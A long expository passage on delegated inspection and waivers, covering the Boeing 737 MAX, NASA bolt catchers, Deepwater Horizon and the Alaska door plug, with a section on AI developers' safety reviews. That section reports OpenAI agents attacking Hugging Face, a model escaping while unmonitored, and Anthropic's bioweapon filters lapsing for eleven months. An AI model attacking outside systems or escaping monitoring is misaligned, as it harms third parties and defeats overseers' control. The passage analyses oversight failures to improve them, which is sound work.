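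In October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The pilots counteracted it more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea. In March 2019, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa, which also crashed. The two crashes killed all 346 people on board.

### What the delegates knew

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) reports on an 18-month investigation. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, so it is one political party's account, but they had about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen official interviews to work from.

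The investigators found that some of Boeing's delegates had important information about MCAS and did not pass it on to the FAA. In 2016 one delegate raised concerns inside Boeing about faulty sensor data and repeated MCAS activation, both of which later contributed to the crashes. Boeing staff dismissed the concerns or did not investigate them thoroughly, and the delegate did not report them to the FAA.

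According to an internal e-mail from June 2013, another delegate agreed with a plan to avoid closer FAA scrutiny and extra pilot training by describing MCAS as part of an existing system. CBS News reported that if the MAX had required simulator training, Boeing could have lost up to $400 million on its contract with Southwest Airlines alone. Peter DeFazio, the committee's chairman, said that Boeing gave the FAA a massive amount of data but never pointed out that MCAS was new.

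Boeing also withheld a test result. One of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and called the outcome "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure acknowledged that Boeing had no legal duty to share the result, but thought its failure to do so was inexcusable.

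The committee was also concerned about undue pressure on the delegates. An international panel of aviation regulators had already reported signs of it in October 2019, and earlier FAA investigations had found Boeing delegates representing the company's interests when they were supposed to represent the agency's. Boeing and the FAA settled those cases in an agreement that took effect in January 2016, 14 months before the FAA approved the MAX. Boeing paid $12 million and faced up to $24 million more if it broke the agreement. It also had to ensure that the two most senior people in the delegates' unit would not act as advocates for the company.

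The agreement may have been too narrow to help, since it applied this restriction to two people and left the other delegates under the same employer. The penalty was also small for a company whose gross profits exceeded $80 billion over the five years when most of the violations occurred.

Independence was also a problem among the FAA's own staff. The committee describes several cases in which FAA engineers judged a Boeing design potentially unsafe and FAA managers overruled them at Boeing's urging. In a draft staff survey from February 2020, 56% of employees in the FAA's certification service thought outside influence on the agency was excessive and was affecting safety. A survey of opinion can't prove that the influence did harm, but it suggests that Boeing's influence reached beyond its own delegates. If so, moving the delegates' work to the FAA would not have been enough to secure independence.

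It is hard to tell how far delegation caused the crashes. Boeing's engineers made poor assumptions about how pilots would react, and could have made them under any certification system. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had followed the rules. The committee examined only Boeing's unit, so its findings don't show whether delegates at other manufacturers behave the same way.

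### The 2020 reform

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It kept the delegation scheme but changed some of the controls:

- The FAA must approve each individual delegate at companies that make large airliners.
- Manufacturers must give the FAA safety-critical information, including details of systems that can move the aircraft's controls without a command from the pilot.
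- The FAA may not delegate findings about critical design features until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will behave.
- Delegates may talk directly to the FAA, which must assign safety advisers to them.
- A supervisor who interferes with a delegate's work breaks the law and can face a civil penalty.

These changes address specific failures on the MAX. With them in place, Boeing would have found it much harder to present MCAS as part of an older system, and the delegate who worried about the sensor in 2016 could have called an FAA adviser.

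However, the company still pays the delegates. The law also set up an expert panel to review manufacturers' delegation units. In February 2024, the panel reported that Boeing had reorganised its unit in a way that reduced the opportunities for interference, but that managers could still retaliate against a delegate through salary decisions or the ranking that determines whom the company lays off first. A ban on interference is hard to enforce against such retaliation, because a manager can give another reason for a slightly smaller pay rise.

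### The case for insiders

A serious argument for letting insiders inspect is that they know the system better. An engineer who has spent ten years on a flight control system knows where it is likely to fail, whereas an outsider may not know what to ask. Outsiders also depend on the company for their information. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, found this kind of weakness after a battery fire on a Boeing 787 in 2013. Boeing had not considered the worst effects of such a fire in its safety assessment, and the FAA did not notice the omission when it reviewed the assessment.

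The MAX case offers some support for using insiders as inspectors. A Boeing delegate saw the danger in 2016, two years before the first crash. An outside inspector might never have found it, because nobody had marked MCAS as new in the mass of data the inspector would have had to work through.

Regulators also lack people. Gujarat's board could not watch 20,000 plants closely, and the Pentagon's agency had too few staff at Sunnyvale to cover weekends. A regulator that takes back all delegated work may end up checking paperwork in a hurry. In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing resume issuing airworthiness certificates for some new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, alternating weeks with the agency's own inspectors, partly to give those inspectors more time to watch production.

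The Gujarat experiment can't settle this argument, because auditors there measured a standard list of pollutants by a standard method, which a stranger could do almost as well as someone who knew the plant. It shows what independence can add when it requires giving up very little knowledge. The MAX shows how badly inspection can fail when knowledgeable people have little independence, but it is one case with nothing to compare it to.

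A study of credit ratings comes closer to separating the two. Griffin and Tang (2011), cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared two teams within a single rating agency. The internal surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than the team with a stronger interest in winning business. Both teams presumably could see much of the same information, so the difference in incentives probably mattered. If so, a company could gain something by separating its inspectors from its sales and production managers, without bringing in outsiders. But rating bonds is very different from inspecting aircraft, and the surveillance team may simply have had better analysts.

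None of this evidence measures how many faults an independent outsider would miss in a complicated product. Without that number, it seems sensible to keep insiders where their knowledge is needed, but to remove any control their employer has over them that is unrelated to that knowledge. For example, a manufacturer's engineer can examine a flight control system while someone outside the chain of command decides the engineer's pay and promotion. The engineer can also send findings to the regulator and the manufacturer at the same time. Outsiders can then repeat a random sample of the work, which takes far fewer people than repeating all of it.

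Where the duty holder does use an outside firm, the length of the appointment affects how well the inspector knows the client and how independent it is. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year when the client's business takes a long time to learn. A fixed term of perhaps three or four years, which the inspected company can neither cut short nor extend, would give an inspector time to learn the product without having to please anyone to keep the job. The fixed term has to come with control over who appoints the next inspector, because Gujarat already limited each audit firm to three years at a plant, and its auditors were still inventing readings when the experiment began.

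## Deciding, recording and refusing a waiver

Even a well-chosen inspector may be ill, delayed or double-booked, and somebody then has to decide whether work may continue without the inspection. Refusing every request for a waiver would waste money, because some required checks add little in a particular case. Agreeing too easily turns the check into a formality, as happened with the N-Prime satellite when a crew had a government inspection point waived with one phone call.

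### From request to record

A duty holder can deal with a request for a waiver in seven steps:

1. Identify the hazard that the check controls. An inspector looks at the root pass of a weld because a crack there could grow until the vessel leaks. If nobody can say what a check is for, nobody can judge the risk of skipping it, and the answer should be no until somebody finds out.
2. Take the request to the person who may waive the check. The duty holder should name this person and a deputy before work starts, and should choose people who understand the hazard and won't get the blame for a late delivery.
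3. Write down the reason so that a stranger could verify it. "Representative's flight cancelled, next arrival Thursday" passes this test and "not required" doesn't.
4. Choose a substitute check, and make sure that it tests for the same hazard.
5. Limit the waiver to particular items and give it an expiry date. Without these limits, a favour for one weld can become the normal way of working.
6. Tell everyone who relies on the result, early enough for them to object.
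7. Count the waivers and review the totals every few months. Ten waivers of one inspection point in a year may mean that the duty holder has too few inspectors, or that the point is in the wrong place.

In the nozzle weld example, suppose the customer's representative can't get to the shop until tomorrow, and the welder wants to cover the root pass this afternoon. A complete record might read as follows.

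| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Check | Customer's inspection of the root pass on one nozzle |
| Hazard | A crack or gap at the root that could grow and leak under pressure |
| Reason | Representative's flight cancelled, next arrival tomorrow at noon |
| Decided by | Customer's chief welding engineer, who doesn't answer for the delivery date |
| Substitute | Prime contractor's inspector examines and photographs the root before the welder covers it |
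| Scope and expiry | This weld only, until the end of today's shift |
| Told | Prime contractor, subcontractor, Authorized Inspector |

The substitute check needs the most thought. An X-ray of the finished weld would reveal many flaws in the root, but it can miss a tight crack that lies at the wrong angle to the beam. Having a second inspector look at the root this afternoon would be closer to the original check.

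The person with authority should refuse a waiver if the next operation will permanently hide the feature and there is no adequate substitute for the inspection. Nobody could correct a wrong decision later, whereas waiting delays the work by a known number of hours. Work should also stop when nobody can reach that person.

It seems better to let people give the schedule as their only reason for requesting a waiver, as long as the person who decides gains nothing from the time saved. A deadline probably prompts most requests, and refusing every request that admits this would encourage people to invent other reasons. The duty holder should also keep refusals on file, because a supervisor who is refused by one manager may ask another.

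### Five inspection points on a shuttle part

The first step is easier if the duty holder chose its mandatory inspection points with particular hazards in mind. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Final Memorandum on Government Mandatory Inspections for Solid Rocket Booster Bolt Catchers* (2004) describes five such points and how inspectors dropped them.

Bolts held the space shuttle's two booster rockets to its large fuel tank. The biggest bolt on each booster weighed about 65 pounds, and explosive charges broke it in two about two minutes after launch. A bolt catcher on the tank trapped the upper half so it couldn't fly off and hit the shuttle.

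NASA delegated the inspection of the catchers to DCMA in November 1996, with mandatory points for the material certificate, the heat treatment, a dye penetrant test, an X-ray of the weld and a final inspection. The wrong metal or a bad heat treatment, for example, would leave a catcher weaker than designed, and nobody could see either fault in the finished part. A step is a good candidate for a mandatory point if a fault there would be dangerous and later work would hide it.

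At least 12 times, DCMA's representatives wrote "no mandatory inspection required" on the inspection documents. They gave no reason and had no approval from NASA, and DCMA's liaison officer couldn't explain the notes afterwards. The representatives had no authority to grant waivers, so the notes were bypasses, even though they looked like waivers.

NASA's Office of Inspector General also examined the available records for 60 catchers made between 1995 and 1998. DCMA should have done 258 mandatory inspections on them, but the records showed 99. DCMA replied that a representative could have done several inspections and stamped them together at the end. The auditors found no evidence of this, though records this poor make it hard to rule out in every case. Of the 99 inspections, 77 were done by representatives who lacked some required training or qualification. Most often they had missed a course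 on NASA's inspection requirements, but 21 of the 77 were inspections of X-rays.

The two agencies also disagreed about what one of the checks involved. NASA believed it had asked DCMA to judge from the X-rays whether the welds were adequate, but DCMA thought it only had to make sure the manufacturer took X-rays. The parties have to agree on what a check involves before anyone can sensibly decide whether to waive it.

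The auditors concluded that DCMA should have rejected every catcher from those years, including the ones on the shuttle Columbia, which broke up on its return to Earth in 2003. Accident investigators could neither confirm nor rule out the bolt catchers as a cause of the damage to Columbia's wing. In response to the memorandum, NASA managers said DCMA would report every month how many of the required inspections it had performed. Had these reports begun earlier, they would have revealed the missed inspections years before the accident.

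### The cement log on the Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas surged up BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, killing 11 people. BP had skipped a check on the well's cement that morning, although a contractor's crew was on the rig to do it.

An oil well is a steel pipe inside a wider hole in the rock. At Macondo, the contractor Halliburton pumped cement down the pipe so that it would flow out at the bottom and fill the gap between the pipe and the rock, sealing off the oil and gas. The cement was more than 18,000 feet down, where nobody could see it. A cement bond log checks the cement indirectly, using sound from an instrument inside the pipe to estimate where the cement is and how well it has sealed.

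The chief counsel of the US presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill reconstructed the decision. On 15 April BP ordered the log from another contractor, Schlumberger, in case the cementing went badly. Schlumberger's technicians flew out on 18 and 19 April. Halliburton finished pumping soon after midnight on the 20th, and on a 7:30 call with its contractors BP concluded that the job had gone well. A BP manager asked on a call that morning whether to run the log, and nobody said yes. The technicians left by helicopter at about 11:15. Estimates put the cost of running the log at between about $128,000 and just over $500,000, and the rig time at eight to twelve hours.

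BP was following a rule it had written five days earlier. The rock around the well was weak, and drilling mud had leaked into it on 9 April, so the engineers mainly feared that cement would leak away too. They drew up a decision tree that began with whether the well lost fluid during cementing. If as much fluid came back up as the crew pumped down, which drillers call "full returns", BP would skip the log. If less came back, the engineers would calculate how high the cement had risen outside the pipe and run the log if it was too low. A plan that BP distributed the same day was looser, counting the job as a success if the crew saw either partial returns or a small rise in pressure that suggests cement is moving up outside the pipe.

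Most operators would not have run a log at this stage, according to the National Commission, but BP's own best practices called for one. The decision tree therefore worked as a standing waiver of that internal rule, with full returns as the substitute check.

### Why full returns were a poor substitute

The crew saw full returns, so BP applied its rule correctly. But full returns showed only that cement had not leaked into the weak rock. They gave little information about where the cement had ended up, whether drilling mud had contaminated it, or whether it had left channels of mud that gas could rise through. BP's technical guidance didn't list full returns as a sign of a good seal.

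The pressure reading wasn't much better. It rose by about 100 pounds per square inch, an increase that one expert described to the National Commission as "nearly unreadable". BP's guidance warned that this reading was unreliable when the cement and the mud had similar weights, as they did at Macondo.

BP also had more reasons for doubt than when it wrote the rule. On 16 April it decided to use six centralizers, devices that hold the pipe in the middle of the hole, although Halliburton's engineer had recommended 21 to avoid channels. On the 19th the crew had trouble with the valves at the bottom of the pipe. BP then circulated about 350 barrels of mud to clean the well before cementing, but bringing mud from the bottom to the surface would have taken 2,760. The only laboratory result it had received on the cement's stability was a failure. BP did not change the decision tree, which was still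 based on lost fluid. A condition that the waiver would lapse if the design changed could have forced BP to reconsider.

The people who applied the rule were also running the well to a schedule, and Halliburton, the contractor that knew more about cement, didn't challenge them. Its engineer was present when BP discussed its criteria for the log, but he never told anyone that full returns couldn't reveal channels. He later testified that he would have recommended a log because of the missing centralizers, but "was never asked".

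### Did skipping the log matter?

The investigators disagreed about this, partly because they disagreed about how the cement had failed. The federal judge who tried the civil claims found in 2014 that skipping the log was a substantial cause of the blowout. He believed that most of the cement had escaped through a break near the bottom of the pipe and never reached its intended place. If so, a log would have shown the top of the cement at the wrong depth, and BP could have tried to repair the cement. He also found that BP had acted mainly to save time and money, and that a prudent operator would have overridden the decision tree.

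The National Commission also faulted BP for not running the log, but its chief counsel was less sure that the log would have made a difference. He thought that a break in the pipe was a remote possibility and that most of the cement had probably reached the right place, where it failed for reasons that may never be known. A log could have revealed channels in the cement outside the pipe. But Schlumberger planned to examine only the cement above the valves, and the counsel thought the oil and gas had entered through the section below them. He still concluded that BP should have run the log or found another way to deal with the risk, because the job was unusually delicate and BP's next steps would leave this cement as the only barrier in the well.

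BP's internal investigators wrote more cautiously that a formal risk assessment might have led the team to take further precautions, which "may have included" a log. Halliburton stressed at the trial that cement jobs often fail and that crews can repair them. It argued that BP could still have prevented the blowout if it had not misread a later pressure test.

The judge's conclusion about cause depends on his account of the broken pipe, but the criticism of the decision doesn't. BP knew of several reasons to doubt the cement, had the crew on the rig, and relied on a test that couldn't settle those doubts.

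### Shorter reviews at OpenAI

When an AI developer does less checking than people expected, at least three things may have happened. The company may have granted a waiver. A check may have lapsed, meaning that it stopped running without anyone deciding to stop it. Or the company may have changed the rule so that what used to be a breach is now allowed.

OpenAI's faster safety testing shows how hard it can be to tell these apart. In April 2025 The Decoder noted reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, a 2023 model. That month, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explained why OpenAI preferred faster tests. The company said it could now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so its evaluations had to keep up. It had built more automated tests and said that experts would continue to do slower "deep dives" to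 make sure those tests measured the right things.

This is a reasonable argument for automation, and a shorter review isn't necessarily worse. But OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for handling models that could cause severe harm, sets no minimum review time in its section on evaluation. OpenAI could cut a review from a month to a week without breaking a rule or granting a waiver, so there would be no decision for an outsider to find. OpenAI could fix this by planning a length for each review and recording the reason for any cut.

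The framework also resembles BP's decision tree in that a simpler test helps decide whether anyone runs a more demanding one. Every covered model goes through the automated tests before release. If its scores stay below set levels, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of internal safety leaders, may recommend no further action. The group can still ask for a deep dive, and OpenAI acknowledges that the automated tests are proxies and that a single round of testing gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. BP's decision tree included no such caution. Even so, OpenAI's arrangement depends on how well the automated scores indicate danger.

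OpenAI can also skip outside testing without a waiver. If it thinks a release warrants deeper testing, it will work with outside evaluators, but only "when available and feasible".

### A clause about rivals

The same framework allows OpenAI to lower its safeguard requirements in an area where another developer has released a model with High or Critical capability (OpenAI's two levels of concern) without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. The clause includes only some of the steps of a good waiver procedure.

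| Step | What the framework provides |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Severe harm from one area of capability, such as biological weapons |
| Who decides | The Safety Advisory Group recommends and OpenAI's leadership decides |
| Reason | A rival's release has raised the risk that already exists in the world |
| Substitute | None, but the remaining safeguards must protect better than the rival's |
| Expiry | None |
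| Who learns of it | The public, with information to support OpenAI's claim |
| Count | None |

OpenAI must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It reasons that its own safeguards can prevent less harm once a dangerous capability is available elsewhere. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. One worry is that companies could use each other's lapses to justify their own. The requirement to remain more protective than the rival limits this, since two companies following the same clause couldn't keep undercutting each other. But the least careful developer would still determine how far the others may lower their safeguards. Leaders who have to compete with that developer also make the final decision, which is a weakness by the standard of the second step.

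The Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. A rival's release could therefore influence an ordinary decision without triggering the duty to tell the public.

In its governance framework of May 2026 and a long post about its safeguards that August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI did not announce any use of the clause. The post described tighter controls. OpenAI had paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face and early evidence suggested that a coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity.

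OpenAI also disclosed that its monitoring had not covered every run in which models used tools. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that the model that escaped was never monitored. OpenAI said it had focused on the work it considered riskiest, which was internal use of its most advanced models and their main training runs. This was a choice about scope and not quite a lapse, but choosing to leave some runs unmonitored carries the same risk as a waiver and deserves a named decision-maker and a review date. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in training or evaluation, which takes roughly 20% of the computing power that the monitored work uses.

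### A filter that was off for eleven months

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found a clearer lapse. It uses classifiers, which are automatic filters, to block its models from helping with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* summarises a risk report the company published in August 2026. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters did not run on the platforms where contractors chat with the models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had this access and generated around 133 million exchanges.

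The cause was a software setting meant only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging that would have sent suspicious exchanges to a reviewer. Nobody seems to have decided that contractors could do without the filter. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of these vendors couldn't have screened out even the less capable attackers the filters were meant to stop.

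Anthropic then had one of its models search everything the contractors and its own staff had typed on these platforms. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from people whose job was to try to provoke bad behaviour. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

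This is fairly reassuring, although it relies on a Claude model to select the conversations for people to read. But Anthropic wrote that the discovery made "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely, and it revised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low. The February report had not considered the contractor platforms.

A waiver procedure can't catch a lapse like this, because nobody asks for permission. The faulty setting also disabled the logs, so the absence of warnings was no evidence of safety. Regularly testing the filter would help. Each week, for example, Anthropic could use every route into the model to send a harmless message that should trigger the filter, and raise an alarm if nothing blocks it.

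### When the company changes the rule

Anthropic also changed a rule outright in February 2026, when a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's commitment to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported at the time, under the headline *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

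The argument for such a change resembles the one for OpenAI's clause. A careful developer that stops alone may hand the lead to less careful ones. But the new condition removes the pause commitment when competition is close, which is when it matters most. Continuing without adequate safeguards would have meant an open breach or an explicit exception under the old policy, but may need neither under the new one.

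Anthropic also reworded its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, which used to cover AI that could "significantly help" dangerous people and now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. The Next Web reports that, by Anthropic's own account, its models may give such people significant help but don't meet the new threshold. Rewording a threshold can be reasonable, since "significantly help" is vague and a safety team needs something it can test. But a change made when models are close to the old threshold, or past it, needs a fuller explanation than one made well in advance.

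Rule changes also distort the count of waivers. If a factory grants 40 waivers of an inspection one year and then abolishes the inspection, it will report none the next year. For a fair comparison, the factory would apply the old rule to the new product and publish the results under both rules.

Companies can make such changes easier to follow. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets Californian and European rules, commits it to publishing material changes and the reasons for them within 30 days, and to presenting them to board members for oversight. OpenAI has been slower to update its older framework. In April 2025 it expected to update that document before any of its models reached the Critical level. In August 2026, with Astra possibly at that level, it was still saying that it would revise the document.

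### When the EU Code excuses outside evaluation

The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, helps developers show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree, with two exceptions, to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models in addition to doing their own testing.

One exception under the Code applies when a developer can't find a suitable evaluator. The developer must have started looking early, for instance with a public call for applicants, and must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. This is stricter than OpenAI's "when available and feasible", because the developer must really search and accept a consequence if the search fails. In its governance framework, OpenAI says only that it "may" seek input from outside evaluators,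 but it is still bound by what it agreed to under the Code.

The other exception applies when the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one whose risks the developer has already assessed and found acceptable. Broadly, the developer must expect no materially different ways for the new model to cause harm, know of no difference in its design or safeguards that would raise the risk, and find that it scores no higher on relevant quick benchmarks. The exception applies to each risk separately, so a model might be exempt from outside evaluation for biological weapons but still need it for hacking. OpenAI also uses this test every six months to decide whether to update its safety report on a model.

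This exception makes sense for a smaller or cheaper version of a model that outsiders have already tested, where repeating all the tests would probably reveal little. It is riskier when benchmarks no longer register gains in capability, which The Next Web reports is true of Anthropic's clearest evaluations. If the old and new models both score 98% on a test, the new one could still be far more capable. A developer that wants to rely on equal scores should first show that the old model scored well below the maximum.

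## Checking the inspector's work

After a duty holder has chosen an inspector and decided who may waive a check, it still has to find out whether the inspections take place and whether they catch anything. It has four main ways to do this, each with a weakness.

| Method | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Witness an inspection | Poor technique, worn equipment, too little time for the job | Whatever the inspector does differently when alone |
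| Repeat an inspection | False sign-offs and missed defects | Features that later work has covered |
| Compare records with the hardware | Signatures without work, and work without signatures | Bad work that looks like good work |
| Analyse recurring defects | One cause behind many small faults | Faults that nobody reports |

Witnessing works best unannounced, and the witness should know the method well enough to spot a shortcut. Witnessing also shows the duty holder how long the job realistically takes. If a proper ultrasonic scan of a weld takes 40 minutes and an inspector has signed for 30 welds in one shift, the duty holder can tell from the records alone that something is wrong.

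An auditor can test whether a record is true by starting from a signature and examining the part. To find work that nobody wrote down, the auditor has to start from the part, look for signs of work such as fresh paint or a new bolt, and then ask for the record.

To find recurring defects, the duty holder should sort reports by cause and by procedure over several years. Measuring how quickly a contractor closes each report, as NASA and Lockheed did before the N-Prime accident, does little to show whether the same fault keeps coming back.

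### How many back-checks are enough

Suppose that a share p of an inspector's sign-offs is false. Someone re-inspects n of them, chosen at random, by a method that always detects a false one. Each back-check has a chance of 1 − p of landing on an honest sign-off. The chance that all n do so is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, so the chance of finding at least one false sign-off is

1 − (1 − p)^n

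If 5% of sign-offs are false, 20 back-checks have about a 64% chance of finding at least one, and 59 have about a 95% chance. Detecting rarer falsification takes many more back-checks.

| Share of sign-offs that are false | Chance with 20 back-checks | Chance with 59 back-checks | Back-checks needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99% | Nearly 100% | 14 |
| 5% | 64% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 18% | 45% | 299 |

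The last column is approximately 3 divided by p. The total number of sign-offs hardly matters when it is large, so 59 back-checks are about as likely to find a false sign-off among 100,000 welds as among 5,000. In a small batch, the chance is slightly higher than the formula gives. If 5 sign-offs in a batch of 100 are false, 20 back-checks have a 68% chance of finding at least one.

Duty holders can easily read too much into a clean result. An inspector who falsifies one sign-off in twenty will still pass 20 back-checks about 36% of the time. After 59 clean back-checks, the duty holder can be fairly confident that fewer than 5% of the sign-offs are false, but not that none are.

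The formula also assumes that a back-check never misses a false sign-off. If back-checks detect only 80% of them, the effective p falls from 5% to 4%, and 20 back-checks have a 56% chance of catching at least one. The selection also has to be random, because an inspector who knows that nobody back-checks the night shift, or the welds at the top of a tall vessel, can limit false sign-offs to those inspections.

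False sign-offs may also come mostly from one person. Suppose ten inspectors sign for 100 welds each, and one of them falsifies half, so 5% of all sign-offs are false. Fifty back-checks chosen at random from all 1,000 welds have about a 92% chance of finding a false one. Checking five welds from each inspector instead raises the chance to 97% and ensures that every inspector's work is checked.

Back-checks can deter falsification as well as detect it, because an inspector who falsifies repeatedly is likely to be caught even if few inspections are repeated. If the duty holder repeats one inspection in ten, an inspector who falsifies ten sign-offs a month has a 65% chance of getting caught in the first month. The auditors in Gujarat knew that engineering colleges would repeat some of their readings, which is probably part of why they reported more honestly.

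### When two inspectors share an error

Many duty holders add a second inspector instead of checking the first one's work. The benefit depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. If each misses 10% of defects, the share that both miss is 10% multiplied by the chance that the second inspector misses a defect the first one missed.

Suppose two inspectors each miss 10% of defects. If their errors are independent, the second misses 10% of the defects the first missed, so together they miss 1%. If the second copies the first, they share every miss, and together they miss 10%, as many as one inspector alone. Out of 1,000 defects, 10 get through in the first case and 100 in the second. If the second inspector copies half the time and inspects properly the other half, 55 get through.

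Two inspectors can make the same error without copying each other. Two people with the same out-of-date drawing will both accept a nozzle in the wrong place, and two X-rays from the same angle will miss the same tight crack. A second inspection or a back-check is therefore most useful when the person doing it uses a different method and records a result before seeing the first one.

A second signature can even do harm if each inspector relaxes because the other is there. If both start to miss 35% of defects, the pair will miss about 12% even if their errors are independent, which is more than a careful inspector would miss alone.

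### A repair that existed only on paper

On 5 January 2024, an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 was climbing out of Portland, Oregon, when a panel blew out of its left side at about 14,800 feet. The panel was a door plug, which fills an exit opening that the airline doesn't need. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries. The two seats nearest the hole were empty, and the pilots landed safely 14 minutes later.

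Four bolts should have stopped the door plug from sliding upward and off its supports, and either of the lower two could have done so alone. All four were already missing when Boeing delivered the airplane, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025).

The supplier Spirit AeroSystems had built the fuselage in Kansas and installed the plug with its bolts. On 1 September 2023, the day after the fuselage reached Boeing's plant in Renton, Washington, Boeing staff found five faulty rivets in the frame beside the plug. One of Spirit's suppliers had installed the rivets. Spirit kept contract mechanics and inspectors at Renton to correct such faults, so they were responsible for the repair.

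On 6 September a Spirit mechanic and a Spirit inspector both recorded that the old rivets had been replaced. Boeing's quality staff looked at the frame the same day and wrote that the rivets were "just painted over". Spirit later said that the mechanic had confused the airplane with another one he was working on. That may be true, but the inspector was supposed to catch such mix-ups, and the second signature was not an independent check if the inspector took the mechanic's word for it.

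Boeing handled this part well. It compared the supplier's record with the hardware and rejected the repair. When Spirit declared the damaged rivets acceptable two days later, Boeing overruled it and insisted on new ones.

### The removal that nobody recorded

Spirit's mechanics needed the plug open to replace the rivets, and only Boeing's staff could open it. Boeing's rules required whoever opened it to create a removal record. The record would have cancelled the earlier approval of the plug, listed the steps for putting it back, and required a quality inspector to approve the result, in effect creating a new mandatory inspection point.

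On 17 September, after more than two weeks of delay, someone noted in Boeing's log of the problem that any removal would have to "[be] written first". But the only door specialist who normally opened plugs was on leave for the next two days. The door manager and the four team members who had logged in at the airplane on the morning of the 18th had never opened one.

Somebody opened the plug that morning anyway and created no removal record. That evening a technician from another team found the plug lying open on a work stand that he needed to move, so he strapped it up out of the way. Spirit's mechanics finished the rivets, and on the evening of the 19th somebody closed the plug without its bolts. No door specialist was on duty. The NTSB never found out who opened or closed it, because nobody it questioned said they knew.

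Boeing employees could have noticed the missing bolts that same evening, when they exchanged text messages about refitting the cabin that included a photograph of the closed plug. The photograph shows three of the four bolt positions, all empty. The employees were discussing the interior and had not been prompted to look for bolts.

The next day a Boeing quality inspector gave final approval to the job that the faulty rivets had delayed. She confirmed that every step of the rivet repair had a signature, and told investigators that final approval didn't involve looking at the airplane. The system had no record of the plug's removal, so there was no step for it that she could ask about, and by then wall panels covered the plug.

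The inspection of the bolts was bypassed, perhaps unwittingly, rather than falsely signed off. Nobody signed for it, and there was no blank signature line for anyone to question. Boeing's system could generate an inspection request only if the person who disturbed the part first reported doing so. If an inspector's job is only to check signatures, even an honest and competent one can't make up for a missing request.

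Boeing had a separate chance to catch the fault through a routine check of the fuselage. It had deferred part of the check while the rivets awaited repair, but staff marked every step except the last as complete. If they had marked each unfinished step as incomplete, an inspector would have had to check the area again for faults such as open holes. The NTSB thought this might have exposed the missing bolts.

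### Would back-checks have found it?

After the accident, the FAA grounded 171 airplanes of this type until inspectors had examined their plugs. Inspectors examined 169 of them, all except the damaged airplane and one whose operator was under sanctions, and found the bolts in place on every one. Missing bolts therefore seem to have been rare. If Boeing had re-inspected 59 of the 171 airplanes at random, it would have had only about a 35% chance of picking the one with the missing bolts.

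Random back-checks are good at detecting habits and poor at detecting single lapses. But failing to record removals looks like a habit at Boeing, so a check aimed at that would have had better odds. It would have had to start from the airplanes rather than the records. When Boeing searched its production records after the accident, it found 62 occasions since 2018 on which staff had opened or removed a plug, all with a proper removal record, but that search couldn't have found a removal that nobody recorded.

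### Ten years of fixes to one procedure

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was Boeing's failure to provide the training, guidance and oversight that its workers needed to follow the removal procedure. The procedure ran to more than 50 pages and listed more cases where staff didn't need a removal record than cases where they did. Boeing executives described it as complex.

Boeing had known about the trouble for at least a decade. It substantially revised the procedure 11 times between 2013 and 2023, and a manager told investigators that each attempt to clarify it had made it more complicated. Between 2018 and 2023 the procedure came up in 16 formal compliance cases with the FAA, nine of which Boeing had reported itself. Boeing sent its workers 12 alerts about it in four years. Its internal audits on several production lines kept finding parts that staff had removed without authorization.

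Boeing was collecting the right information, but it responded to each case by adding a paragraph or sending a reminder, without finding out whether the previous reminder had worked. Inadequate training made matters worse. Door workers learned on the job from more experienced colleagues, and Boeing kept no record of which tasks each worker had practised. Many of the people it hired in 2022, when it was trying to raise production, had never worked in manufacturing.

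The NTSB was more cautious about pressure on the production line. Most of the workers it interviewed considered the pressure normal, but some feared reprisals for speaking up. The agency planned a wider survey but dropped it after a seven-week strike halted production, because the answers would no longer have reflected conditions in September 2023.

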